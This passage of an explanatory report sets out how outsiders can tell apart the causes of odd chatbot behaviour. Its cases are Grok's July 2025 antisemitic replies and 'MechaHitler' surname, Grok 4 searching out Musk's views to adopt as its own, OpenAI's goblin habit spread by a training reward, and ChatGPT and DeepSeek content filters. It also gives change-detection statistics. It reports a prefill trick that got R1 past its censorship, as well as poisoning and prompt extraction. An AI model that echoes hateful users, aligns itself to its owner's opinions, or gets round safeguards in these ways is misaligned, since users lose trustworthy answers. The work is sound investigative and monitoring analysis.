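| Traces | The text itself and any record of edits | Training examples, training records and new weights | A setting in the software that runs the model; the prompt and training data look normal |

A fixation caused by an edited prompt should start suddenly, without a new model, and affect every user of that version of the service, including those starting new conversations. It should appear in answers to unrelated questions. The replies are likely to repeat a few points in different words, because the model reads the same text each time. If the operator runs the same model in another product with a different prompt, the topic should be absent there. When someone deletes the line from the prompt, the fixation should stop within minutes or hours.

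The public record of 14 May matches most of this description, but not every operator instruction would. A narrowly worded instruction affects only its own subject, and a company may release a new prompt to a few users at a time, which would make the start look gradual. If the operator used fine-tuning instead, the fixation would begin with a new set of weights and last until the company replaced them. Users would see the same signs if an outsider had poisoned the fine-tuning data, because the difference is who chose the examples.

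## Accidents that look like poisoning or instruction

A chatbot can also develop a strange habit without anyone planting or ordering it. Between 2024 and 2026, xAI and OpenAI blamed such habits on old instructions restored by mistake, a model's guess about its owner's wishes, a training reward that encouraged the wrong behavior, and a faulty filter. Outsiders could check some of these explanations, but others depend largely on the company's word.

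### Grok's 16 hours in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, an X account named Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods. According to *MechaHitler*, a video reconstruction by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the account was fake and used a stolen photograph and an intentionally Jewish-sounding name. When users asked Grok about the posts, it replied "and that surname? Every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. CBS News reports that Grok then named Adolf Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with the problem. Grok wrote several times that it had misidentified the person, but it returned to the Steinberg story, sometimes in the same conversation.

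Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that several users shared replies with the same catchphrase. This part of the episode therefore resembled a fixation. Other replies were inconsistent, with Grok praising Hitler when a user baited it, then calling him a genocidal monster in answer to a follow-up question. 80,000 Hours points out that people shared the praise rather than the condemnation.

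xAI published its explanation late on Friday 11 July. As Engadget reports, the company traced the return of old instructions to the prompt to an update, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, of an "upstream code path", meaning software that handles Grok's input before the model reads it. xAI said that the model itself was not at fault and that its other products had no such problem. It switched off Grok's replies on X at 3:13 p.m. the next day, about 16 hours later.

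There were 11 old instructions, most of them harmless, such as replying in the language of the post. xAI says it ran ablations to find the harmful ones, which means removing components one at a time to see whether the behaviour stops. Willison (2025) quotes the three lines that xAI blamed. One was an instruction to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending the politically correct. Another was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The last was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

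None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler. They would probably have produced a chatty reply in a thread about gardening, but in a thread full of antisemitic jokes, following them meant sounding like the people making the jokes. Each hateful reply then became part of the thread, so Grok had more of the same tone to match the next time somebody tagged it.

If this is right, the prompt made Grok tend to imitate, and the content it imitated came from X users. The episode was not an operator instruction, because nobody meant the old lines to be in use, although xAI's staff had presumably written them on purpose at some point. It was not a simple case of retrieval-time poisoning either. Whoever ran the Steinberg account was apparently trying to outrage people, not to influence Grok, but other users later baited Grok deliberately.

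The public record supports xAI's account of the timing. Eleven at night in California is eight in the morning in Poland, and 80,000 Hours found that Polish users received crude replies about politicians that morning, a day after Grok had answered in a neutral tone. We have only xAI's word for the rest, including that the old lines returned by accident, that the model was not responsible, and that the ablations identified the right lines. In its statement, xAI did not report how many replies it tested or how often each version of the prompt produced hate speech.

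xAI had earlier given different explanations. On 8 July it wrote about updating the model "where training could be improved". The next day Musk posted that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". PC Gamer reports that he later blamed "a system prompt regression", meaning that the prompt had reverted to a worse state. Musk's remark about compliance fits xAI's final account, since an order to match users' tone makes a chatbot easy to manipulate. On its own, though, the remark shifts the blame to users, and Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

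The episode is harder to interpret because xAI made a separate, deliberate edit to Grok's public prompt around 6 or 7 July. xAI instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. Fortune (2025) reports that Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, linked this edit to a rightward tilt in Grok's answers. According to The Decoder, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions in a New York Times test by 11 July.

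Within about two days of each other, an operator instruction and an apparent accident changed the text that Grok received. Outsiders could read only the instruction, which was public, and many blamed it. xAI then deleted the line about political incorrectness, which looked like an admission that the line was at fault. But Willison (2025), in *Grok*, found the same line in the prompt of Grok 4, the next model, on 11 July. xAI evidently did not think the line alone would cause a repeat.

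### Messing's case for a training change

Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, doubted that the deleted line explained the episode. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he argued that a company trying to prevent hateful replies would do so in the later stages of training, or at least run a separate model to detect hate speech. Relying on one line in the prompt to keep Grok away from Nazi rhetoric, he said, would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He thought a change in training was a more likely cause, particularly because the prompt had not explicitly forbidden Nazi rhetoric.

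Messing gave this interview before xAI published its explanation, so he was judging the public line and not the old instructions. His objection is weaker against the old instructions, which did not have to mention Nazis because they told Grok to copy the tone of people who did. He also had in mind the safeguards a careful company would build, which xAI may not have had. On 8 July xAI said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests that any earlier filter was weak or missing.

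He was right, though, that the weights matter. A model that has seen hateful posts in pretraining can mimic their style and substance, and xAI trains Grok partly on posts from X. Messing thought looser moderation might have made those posts more hateful over time, but said it was hard to know without seeing the data. Even if it had, a gradual drift in the training data would not explain an overnight change in outputs.

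A newly installed model could explain Grok's antisemitic replies. 80,000 Hours cites "decent evidence" that xAI had quietly put a new reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers) into service the weekend before. If so, xAI may have used the old instructions with a model nobody had tested them on, and both the prompt and the weights would be part of the cause. According to the video, Musk also announced, a few hours after Grok's replies returned, that xAI was giving up on fixing the problem with a better system prompt. He complained that the attempts made Grok too left-wing, so this is poor evidence that the antisemitism came from the weights, but it does suggest that xAI had trouble overriding the weights with a prompt.

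The old lines are still the best available explanation, because they fit the sudden start and Grok's tendency to echo users. But even perfect ablations would show only that the replies depended on those lines, not that a different model would have reacted to them in the same way.

### Grok 4's surname and its searches for Musk

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon found that it sometimes gave its surname as "MechaHitler". In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI explained that Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the internet for one and found a viral meme about the events of 8 July. The jokes about one failure had become the source of another. To a user, the answer could have looked like the work of a poisoner or a prankster at xAI, but the people who spread the meme were not trying to name a chatbot.

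xAI responded on 15 July by adding instructions to the prompt. They told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. The explanation is plausible, and the fix matches it, but Willison's post includes no search record from one of these conversations.

Another of Grok 4's habits looked far more deliberate. When asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion first. Using a paid account, Willison reproduced this on his first attempt with the question "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." In its visible reasoning, Grok wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". It searched X for his posts on the conflict and then answered "Israel".

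Willison checked whether xAI had told Grok to follow its owner, Musk, by asking Grok for its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk. The prompt had Grok search for sources representing all sides of a controversy. It also allowed Grok to reveal its instructions to anyone who asked, which Willison took as a sign that xAI was not trying to hide them. This was good evidence that xAI had given no such instruction, but not proof, because a model's copy of its own prompt can be incomplete.

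He then changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", as another user had suggested. This time Grok ignored the request for one word, ran three web searches and two searches of X, and gave a long answer with a table of arguments for both sides. An order to follow Musk on the Middle East should have affected both versions, but the answer changed when the question no longer asked for Grok's own opinion.

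Willison's best guess was that Grok had worked out whose opinion to look for. The steps would go roughly like this:

1. The system prompt identifies the model as Grok 4, built by xAI.
2. The weights contain the widely known fact that Musk owns xAI.
3. A user asks for Grok's opinion, and Grok's training has taught it that an AI has none.
4. The search tool offers a way to find something that could stand in for one, such as a statement by the company or its owner.

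No single step contains an instruction to agree with Musk, but the result is much the same as if one did. An accident and an instruction should differ in which questions trigger the behavior. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok 4 searched for Musk's views when asked about abortion, the First Amendment and immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango. That fits Willison's guess, though a narrowly worded instruction could produce the same pattern.

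xAI's explanation of 15 July was close to his. The company said the model reasoned that it had no opinion, but knew who had made it and searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". Two days earlier, a comment in the published prompt had promised "a fix to the underlying model", which implies that xAI located the tendency in the weights. In the meantime, the company added a line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

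These tests do not rule out deliberate training. xAI could have rewarded answers that agreed with Musk, which would have left nothing in the prompt for Willison to find. In one reported run, Grok was asked the same question about the conflict, searched for its own previous statements instead of Musk's, and answered "Palestine". This is slight evidence against such training, since a model trained to follow Musk would ideally not do that, but it is only one run, and Willison ran each of his two wordings only once. Grok's visible reasoning is also text that the model generates, so it may not accurately explain why the model ran a search.

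### How a training reward spread goblins

The best documented of these accidents is a stranger habit that OpenAI's models developed. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how ChatGPT began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in their investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming until a bigger one followed with GPT-5.4.

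The habit was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's selectable personalities, whose system prompt asked for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other responses, calculated as (66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5).

The part of the Nerdy prompt that OpenAI quotes did not mention goblins, so the company looked at the training behind the personality. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt it through reinforcement learning, with a separate reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. The company used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward signal gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company examined.

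Even a small preference of this kind can have a large effect, because training repeats it. In a simplified model, each round of training multiplies the odds of a goblin by the same factor, m:

odds after n rounds = starting odds × mⁿ

If the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and m is 1.2, then after 20 rounds they are about 38 to 1,000, and nearly 4% of answers contain a goblin. These numbers are invented, and real training is less regular. This can happen without anyone wanting goblins, as long as answers that contain them score slightly higher for playfulness.

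Goblins also appeared in ordinary answers, where OpenAI had not applied the Nerdy reward. The model uses the same weights to produce both kinds of answer, so an adjustment that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. For instance, a tenfold rise in Nerdy answers would come with a roughly tenfold rise elsewhere, from a much lower starting point.

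Clean training text tends to keep a backdoor from activating without its trigger. It presumably did little to limit mentions of goblins, since an occasional creature in a metaphor does not make an answer wrong.

OpenAI then made the habit worse by reusing the model's answers as examples for fine-tuning. A model that has learned to mention goblins writes examples that contain them, and training on those examples makes it more likely to mention them again. The company found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with others that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate. Although nobody planted the goblins, the result statistically resembles the experiment in which Shu and colleagues planted mentions of McDonald's in training answers.

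OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt to suppress mentions of the creatures. Someone who found that instruction might easily mistake it for the cause of the goblin mentions.

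OpenAI's account is detailed, and the company has no obvious reason to invent it. But the figures are its own, and its explanation of how goblins spread to ordinary answers depends mostly on two rates rising together. A stronger test would train the same model twice, once with the Nerdy reward and once without it, but OpenAI does not report doing this. It concludes only that the evidence "suggests" a transfer from the Nerdy training.

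Most verbal habits have no such explanation. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a verbal tic as a recurring expression only weakly connected to what the conversation needs. They review research on words that models overuse, such as "delve", and find that training on people's preferences plausibly contributes, but that the mechanism remains unsettled. A stray mention of a goblin is also a milder problem than a paragraph about farm murders in a reply about baseball.

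A company's fix for such a habit can also mislead outsiders. Wu and colleagues report that on 25 September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with a version that repeats itself less, but kept the same name in its API (the connection through which other companies' software uses the model). Anyone who did not read Xiaomi's notice could have thought the change in outputs came from an edited prompt.

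### The name ChatGPT could not write

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. According to a press report kept by the AI Incident Database, the chatbot would stop partway through its answer, delete the text it had already shown and display the error "I'm unable to produce a response". This was the opposite of a fixation, but people proposed the same kinds of theory to explain it. Some guessed that ChatGPT was protecting David Mayer de Rothschild, a prominent environmentalist.

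The way the answers failed pointed to a filter. A model that has learned or been instructed to avoid a subject normally writes a refusal in sentences, rather than starting an answer and then erasing it. Willison (2024) also noted that only the consumer versions of ChatGPT failed, while OpenAI's API was unaffected. If poisoned training data had damaged the model, the API should have failed too. This comparison alone does not rule out the consumer version's system prompt as the cause, but together with the deleted text it makes a filter much the best explanation.

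OpenAI largely confirmed this. It first said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, and later that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". *ChatGPT down worldwide, in time for Apple Intelligence upgrade* (2024) reports that the company declined to say whether a request under European privacy law had played a part.

The same thing happened with other names, and not all of those blocks look like mistakes. In *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, 404 Media reproduced the error with two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Another blocked name was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had complained that ChatGPT defamed him. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that several names still produced the error after OpenAI had fixed it for David Mayer.

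Benj Edwards of Ars Technica traced the filter on Hood's name to April 2023, after OpenAI settled with Hood. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* dismissed his explanation as speculation, and Edwards replied in the comments that it was not speculation. If he is right, someone at OpenAI blocked Hood's name on purpose, while David Mayer's was blocked by mistake, even though users saw the same error message for both.

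### Cause, intent and visible pattern

The causes in this table are the best-supported explanations, and for Grok and the goblins they come mainly from the companies.

| Case | Cause | What people intended | Visible pattern | Easily mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic replies, July 2025 | Old prompt lines told Grok to match the tone of hateful threads | xAI says it did not mean to use the lines; some users baited Grok | Sudden start; repeated catchphrase; contradictory replies; ended when xAI switched Grok off | An order from xAI, or retraining on hateful posts |
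| Grok 4's surname | A web search found a meme about Grok | The meme's authors were joking about Grok, not trying to rename it | "MechaHitler" in answer to questions about its name | Retrieval-time poisoning, or a prank by staff |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views | The model apparently inferred whose opinion should stand in for its own | xAI said it did not want this | Appeared on controversial subjects; changed with the wording of the question | An instruction to agree with Musk |
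| OpenAI's goblins | A reward for a playful style favoured creature words, and reused answers spread them | OpenAI wanted playfulness, not goblins | Grew over several models; strongest in one personality; present in others | Poisoned training data, or a line in the prompt |
| ChatGPT and David Mayer | A filter blocked the name | OpenAI called this block a mistake; it may have blocked other names on purpose | Answer stopped and disappeared; API unaffected | Deliberate censorship, or a gap planted in the model |

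## Tests that need only the chatbot's answers

Many of the causes described so far produce similar transcripts, but they differ in when they start and stop and in which questions and chatbot versions they affect. An outsider can investigate these differences by asking the chatbot questions and keeping careful records. The results can help narrow down which part of the service changed, but they provide much less evidence about who changed it or why.

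### Times of onset and end

An investigator should save the full text of every answer, along with the exact question, the product, its settings and the time with its time zone. For answers from a social network, the investigator should also save the thread, because replies can disappear, as many of Grok's did on 14 May 2025.

The fixation began some time between the last normal answer and the first strange one, and that gap can be wide. xAI dated its prompt change to 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, when few Americans would have been asking Grok about baseball, so an investigator relying only on public posts might have placed the start hours too late. The gap is even wider when the topic appears rarely. If it appears in 5% of answers, the investigator will need 20 questions on average to see it once.

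Strange outputs that start suddenly just after the release of a new model are evidence for a cause in the weights, such as training-time poisoning. If there was no release, a sudden start suggests a cause in the prompt or in retrieved text. Both inferences can fail because companies do not announce every release.

The end of the symptom is usually more informative, because restoring old weights normally takes longer than editing a prompt. But if the operator filters the answers or switches the chatbot off, as xAI did in July, the symptom ends quickly whatever the cause.

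### How often the topic appears

An investigator who collects only strange answers cannot tell how common they are. Estimating this requires a list of questions chosen in advance, preferably at random from a large collection of real ones. Each question should go into a new conversation, and the investigator should decide beforehand what counts as a mention of the topic.

When Gizmodo tested Grok on 14 May, one of three answers mentioned South Africa. If the questions had been chosen at random, that result would be compatible with a true rate of strange answers anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

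Larger samples give much narrower ranges. Suppose the hardware retailer's chatbot mentions lead pipes in 30 of 300 answers to randomly chosen questions. The estimated rate is 10%, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = 0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 300) = 0.10 ± 0.034

Here p is the share of answers that mention the topic and n is the number of answers. The interval runs from 6.6% to 13.4%, and about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.

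If the 30 mentions come from questions on many subjects, retrieval-time poisoning becomes less likely, and a line in the system prompt or a broad change to the weights becomes more likely. The range of subjects does not distinguish well between a system prompt and changed weights, because overfitted fine-tuning can also affect unrelated answers.

Asking some questions ten times each also helps. A topic that appears in every answer to certain questions and never in answers to others suggests retrieved text or a trigger, while one that appears in some answers to almost any question suggests the prompt or the weights. The formula above gives too narrow an interval for this kind of sample, because ten answers to the same question tend to be similar.

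Repetition can mislead in other ways. A service may store an answer and reuse it, which makes the model look more consistent than it is. Gizmodo wondered whether Grok replied normally to the famous joke post on candles because it had already received requests about it. A service may also send requests to different servers, only some of which have a fault. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. A fixation in 16% of answers could mean that every answer has a 16% chance of it, or that about one request in six reaches a server that always produces it.

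### What 300 normal answers can rule out

If none of the 300 answers mentions lead pipes, the formula for the interval gives 0 ± 0, which is obviously too confident. The investigator can ask instead how high the true rate could be before a clean sample became surprising. With a true rate of p, the chance of 300 normal answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

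The rule of three says that if n random questions produce no cases, the rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The rule also helps date the end of a fixation. If the topic had been appearing in 5% of answers, about 60 normal answers in a row would be good evidence that the rate had fallen.

A bound of 1% does not rule out a real fixation. In the earlier example of 250 poisoned conversations among 50,000, the topic appeared in about 0.5% of answers. A sample of 300 answers would miss it 22% of the time, since 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22.

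The rule is no use for ruling out a rare trigger, because it bounds only the average rate over the kinds of questions in the sample. Suppose a backdoor makes the chatbot mention lead pipes every time a question contains a certain invented word, and one question in a million contains it. The chance that any of the 300 questions includes the word is about 0.03%, so the investigator would see 300 normal answers 99.97% of the time if the backdoor existed and 100% of the time if it did not. The sample is therefore practically no evidence about whether the backdoor exists, even though the 1% bound on the overall rate is correct.

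Collecting users' reports of strange answers is a better way to look for a trigger than asking more random questions. Investigators can look for a word, name or language that the reports share, then ask the same questions with and without it.

### The same questions through different channels

An app, a bot on a social network and a developer's API may all use the same weights but different prompts, search tools and filters. If the topic appears in one channel and not in another, the cause is probably something the two do not share.

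| Result | What it favours | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Topic appears only in the social-media bot | The bot's prompt, or posts it reads | The bot may run a different version of the model |
| Topic appears in the app, the bot and the API | The weights | The company may add the same hidden line everywhere |
| Topic appears only with search on | Retrieved text, including poisoned pages | The search setting may also change the prompt or the model |
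| Topic persists with search off | The weights or the prompt | Memories and earlier messages may still be in the input |
| Topic appears in downloaded weights run without a system prompt | The weights, whether through poisoning, a deliberate choice or an accident | Someone may have altered the copy |
| Topic is absent from downloaded weights | The service's prompt, search or filter | The service may use newer weights, or a prompt may switch the behaviour on |

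The investigator should send the same questions to every channel, such as the app and the API, at about the same time, in the same language and without stored memories. If the tests are days apart, a difference between channels may only reflect a change the company made in between. If the topic appears in only one channel, the next step is usually to look for an operator instruction in that channel, for example through prompt extraction.

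The comparison with search on and off is easy to get wrong. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) sent politically sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots with search enabled. DeepSeek's service automatically determined whether to run a search. Excluding questions it blocked immediately, it answered 22.4% of questions when it searched and 88.3% when it didn't.

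The service may have searched mainly for questions that it was likely to block anyway, so this pattern doesn't show that searching caused the blocking. Baidu's chatbot showed the opposite pattern, answering 65% of the time after completing a search but only 2.2% of the time after abandoning one. An investigator should therefore test the same questions with search on and off, rather than compare questions that led to a search with those that did not.

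### DeepSeek's app and its weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its models and also runs its own chatbot service. Its models avoid some political subjects. This is a different symptom from a fixation, but outsiders can compare the chatbot service's answers with those of the published models in the same way.

Fortune (2025) reported in January that the hosted version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, wrote several paragraphs about human-rights violations against the Uyghurs, which were then abruptly replaced with a stock message. Since the model had written an answer, something outside it must have removed the text. Ablove's team found direct evidence of such filters in March by decrypting the traffic between its own browser and the chatbot services. The team asked 80 questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, repeating each version five times.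 DeepSeek, then using its V3 model, blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once.

Whenever DeepSeek blocked a question or an answer, the traffic contained a content-filter code. But on the screen, a block that came before any answer could look like an ordinary refusal by the model. When the team asked "Who is the leader of China?", the filter usually cut off the answer after the model had started it.

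Fortune also found censorship much less consistent in R1's distillations, the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers and that people can run on a laptop. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) showed that the full R1 model is itself censored. Tested with 30 generated questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, R1 censored every answer on 66 of the topics. It typically skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China. Someone who tested only the distillations might therefore wrongly conclude that all the censorship was in the online service.

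The same team collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and other companies' models did not. The distillations censored at most 0.30% of these prompts, and V3 censored about 13%. A local test is therefore good evidence about a service only if both use the same weights.

The same model can produce different results on two hosts. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to R1, through both DeepSeek's own service and Amazon's cloud service, and to six other chatbots. They measured how much each chatbot's answers differed from the rest. R1 stood out on these questions only when accessed through DeepSeek's service, and neither version stood out on questions about the United States.

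This result alone would suggest that filters or other settings in DeepSeek's service explain the difference, but tests by Naseh and colleagues show strong censorship in the weights too. The conflict may arise partly because the studies used different questions and measures. A host can also change a model's behaviour through small details of the input. Naseh and colleagues recovered full answers to 97.86% of the censored prompts by making R1 begin its reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", sometimes several times. There is no evidence that Amazon did anything similar, but an investigator who wants to test only the weights should run them directly and record the exact input.

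The language of the prompt also affects how often a model refuses. Naseh and colleagues translated the 10,030 prompts and found that R1 censored 99.57% of them in Chinese but only 61.16% in Farsi. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that another Chinese model, GLM-Z1, accurately answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused questions on several of the same subjects in Chinese. A tester who uses the API in English and the app in Chinese could therefore mistake a difference the model learned in training for a filter in the app.

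Detecting a small difference between channels requires a large sample. An evaluation by NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese state narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in one test the rate for DeepSeek V3.1 was 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. Because the weights ran locally, the article attributes the pattern to the model rather than a filter. An investigator would need about 900 answers from each channel to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 2.5%.

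A model can also learn a fixed refusal message in training, so the message alone doesn't prove there is a filter. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 1,000 ordinary examples and ten questions about Taiwan, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal. The model then censored 98.5% of new questions about Taiwan. Real filters can be less consistent. Across the five services that Ablove and colleagues studied, output filters removed at least one answer for 349 queries, but removed the answer in all five attempts for only 29 of them.

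The best-supported conclusion about DeepSeek is that censorship occurs in both the model's weights and the service around it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also distinguishes the weights from the service, and calls the boundary between them "empirically opaque" for models with closed weights. Outsiders can compare such a company's app with its API, but they cannot remove everything the company may have placed around the model.

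### Detecting a silent change

The comparisons above test for a known topic. Statistical tests can also show whether a chatbot's answers have changed in general, which helps date an unannounced release.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that compares two sets of answers to the same prompts. The sets might come from an API and a trusted copy of the weights, or from the same API on different dates. The test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates:

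distance = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set, so the distance between the sets should be near zero. To see whether an observed distance could be due to chance, researchers can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the sets really differ, the observed distance should be larger than nearly all the shuffled distances.

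With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. In these trials, the difference was either a watermark or quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save computing costs. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples. This worked even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so a change to the weights can have measurable effects on unrelated subjects.

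In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The results cover only those services at that time and do not show why each one differed. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers say they did not share the work with any provider before publication.

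Later researchers used the method to investigate "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that one such service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave statistically different answers from the official ones. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A backdoor with a rare trigger would pass because the sampled prompts, like 300 random questions, would be unlikely to contain the trigger.

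*You've Changed* (2025) takes a related approach, applying a standard statistical test to text generated on different dates. The test can detect subtle prompt injection as well as a new model, so it is more sensitive but no better at identifying a cause. The paper also proposes community-run "observatories" that would collect chatbot outputs for everyone to use. These would help with fixations, because nobody can collect a chatbot's normal answers after a fixation starts.

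*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper way to monitor models continuously. The method is to send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to the most likely next tokens. Averages of these numbers can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. The researchers monitored 189 API endpoints (particular models from particular providers) hourly for more than four months and found 37 likely changes.

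Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities, but these included all the xAI models available there. A monitor of this kind could not have observed Grok's bot on X. But if it had found xAI's API unchanged on 14 May 2025, this would have been modest evidence that the cause was specific to the bot, though the bot and the API might have run different models.

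B3IT, the method that Chauvin and colleagues published in 2026, works without these probabilities. It uses inputs for which two possible next tokens have almost exactly the same score. At a low temperature (a setting that reduces randomness), even a tiny change in the scores breaks the tie:

odds of one token against the other = e^(difference in scores ÷ temperature)

At a temperature of 0.01, a difference of zero gives odds of 1 to 1, but a difference of 0.05 gives odds of about 148 to 1, so one of the tokens practically disappears from the answers. In a test on altered open models, B3IT did about as well as the best black-box alternative at roughly one-thirtieth of the cost.

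The researchers monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days in early 2026 and found lasting changes in eight. One of these is confirmed in a provider's public log as a redirection from one Mistral model to another. They sampled each endpoint once a day and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, so they would have missed a fixation that ended within hours.

Neither monitoring method can distinguish a prompt change from new weights, and even a hardware change can alter the results. A change detected on the day the fixation began is worth investigating, but it may not have caused the fixation.

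### A worked example with three causes

Suppose that the retailer's chatbot suddenly starts mentioning lead pipes, does so in answers to unrelated questions and stops within hours. Bayes' rule provides a way to combine these observations:

P(cause | observations) ∝ P(cause) × P(observations | cause)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The investigator calculates the right-hand side for each cause, then scales the results so they add up to 100%. The numbers below are invented, and the three causes start out equally likely.

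| | Training-time poisoning | Retrieval-time poisoning | Prompt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| P(sudden onset given the cause) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| P(unrelated questions affected given the cause) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| P(end within hours given the cause) | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Product of the three observations | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.360 |
| Final probability | 2% | 3% | 95% |

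The probability of a prompt change is 0.360 ÷ (0.006 + 0.012 + 0.360) = 95%. This is roughly Guzdial's argument from speed and scope, plus an observation about the end.

Multiplying the numbers assumes that the observations are independent once the cause is known, which is probably false. If a poisoned model suddenly talks about pipes in answers to everyone, its operator will notice quickly and may restore the old weights the same day. The chance of a fast end is then much higher than the 5% in the table, perhaps 30%. Similarly, planted posts could affect unrelated questions if the software added popular posts to every input. Such posts would tend to arrive suddenly and fade quickly, so the three observations would often occur together.

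To allow for this, the investigator should estimate each probability given the observations already used:

P(all three | cause) = P(sudden | cause) × P(unrelated | cause, sudden) × P(fast end | cause, sudden, unrelated)

With invented values that reflect these links, the products become:

- Training-time poisoning: 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.036
- Retrieval-time poisoning: 0.60 × 0.08 × 0.80 = 0.038
- Prompt change: 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.360

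The probability of a prompt change falls from 95% to 83%, although the observations are exactly the same.

Now suppose the operator switched to a new model that day. A fixation from poisoned training data would nearly always start with such a switch, so the chance of a switch on the same day might be 90%. If planted pages caused the fixation, a switch that day would be a coincidence, with a chance of perhaps 1.5%. If a prompt change caused it, the chance might be 10%, because companies often edit the prompt when they introduce a new model. Multiplying the previous products by these numbers makes training-time poisoning almost as likely as a prompt change.

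| Assumption | Training-time poisoning | Retrieval-time poisoning | Prompt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent observations | 2% | 3% | 95% |
| Linked observations | 8% | 9% | 83% |
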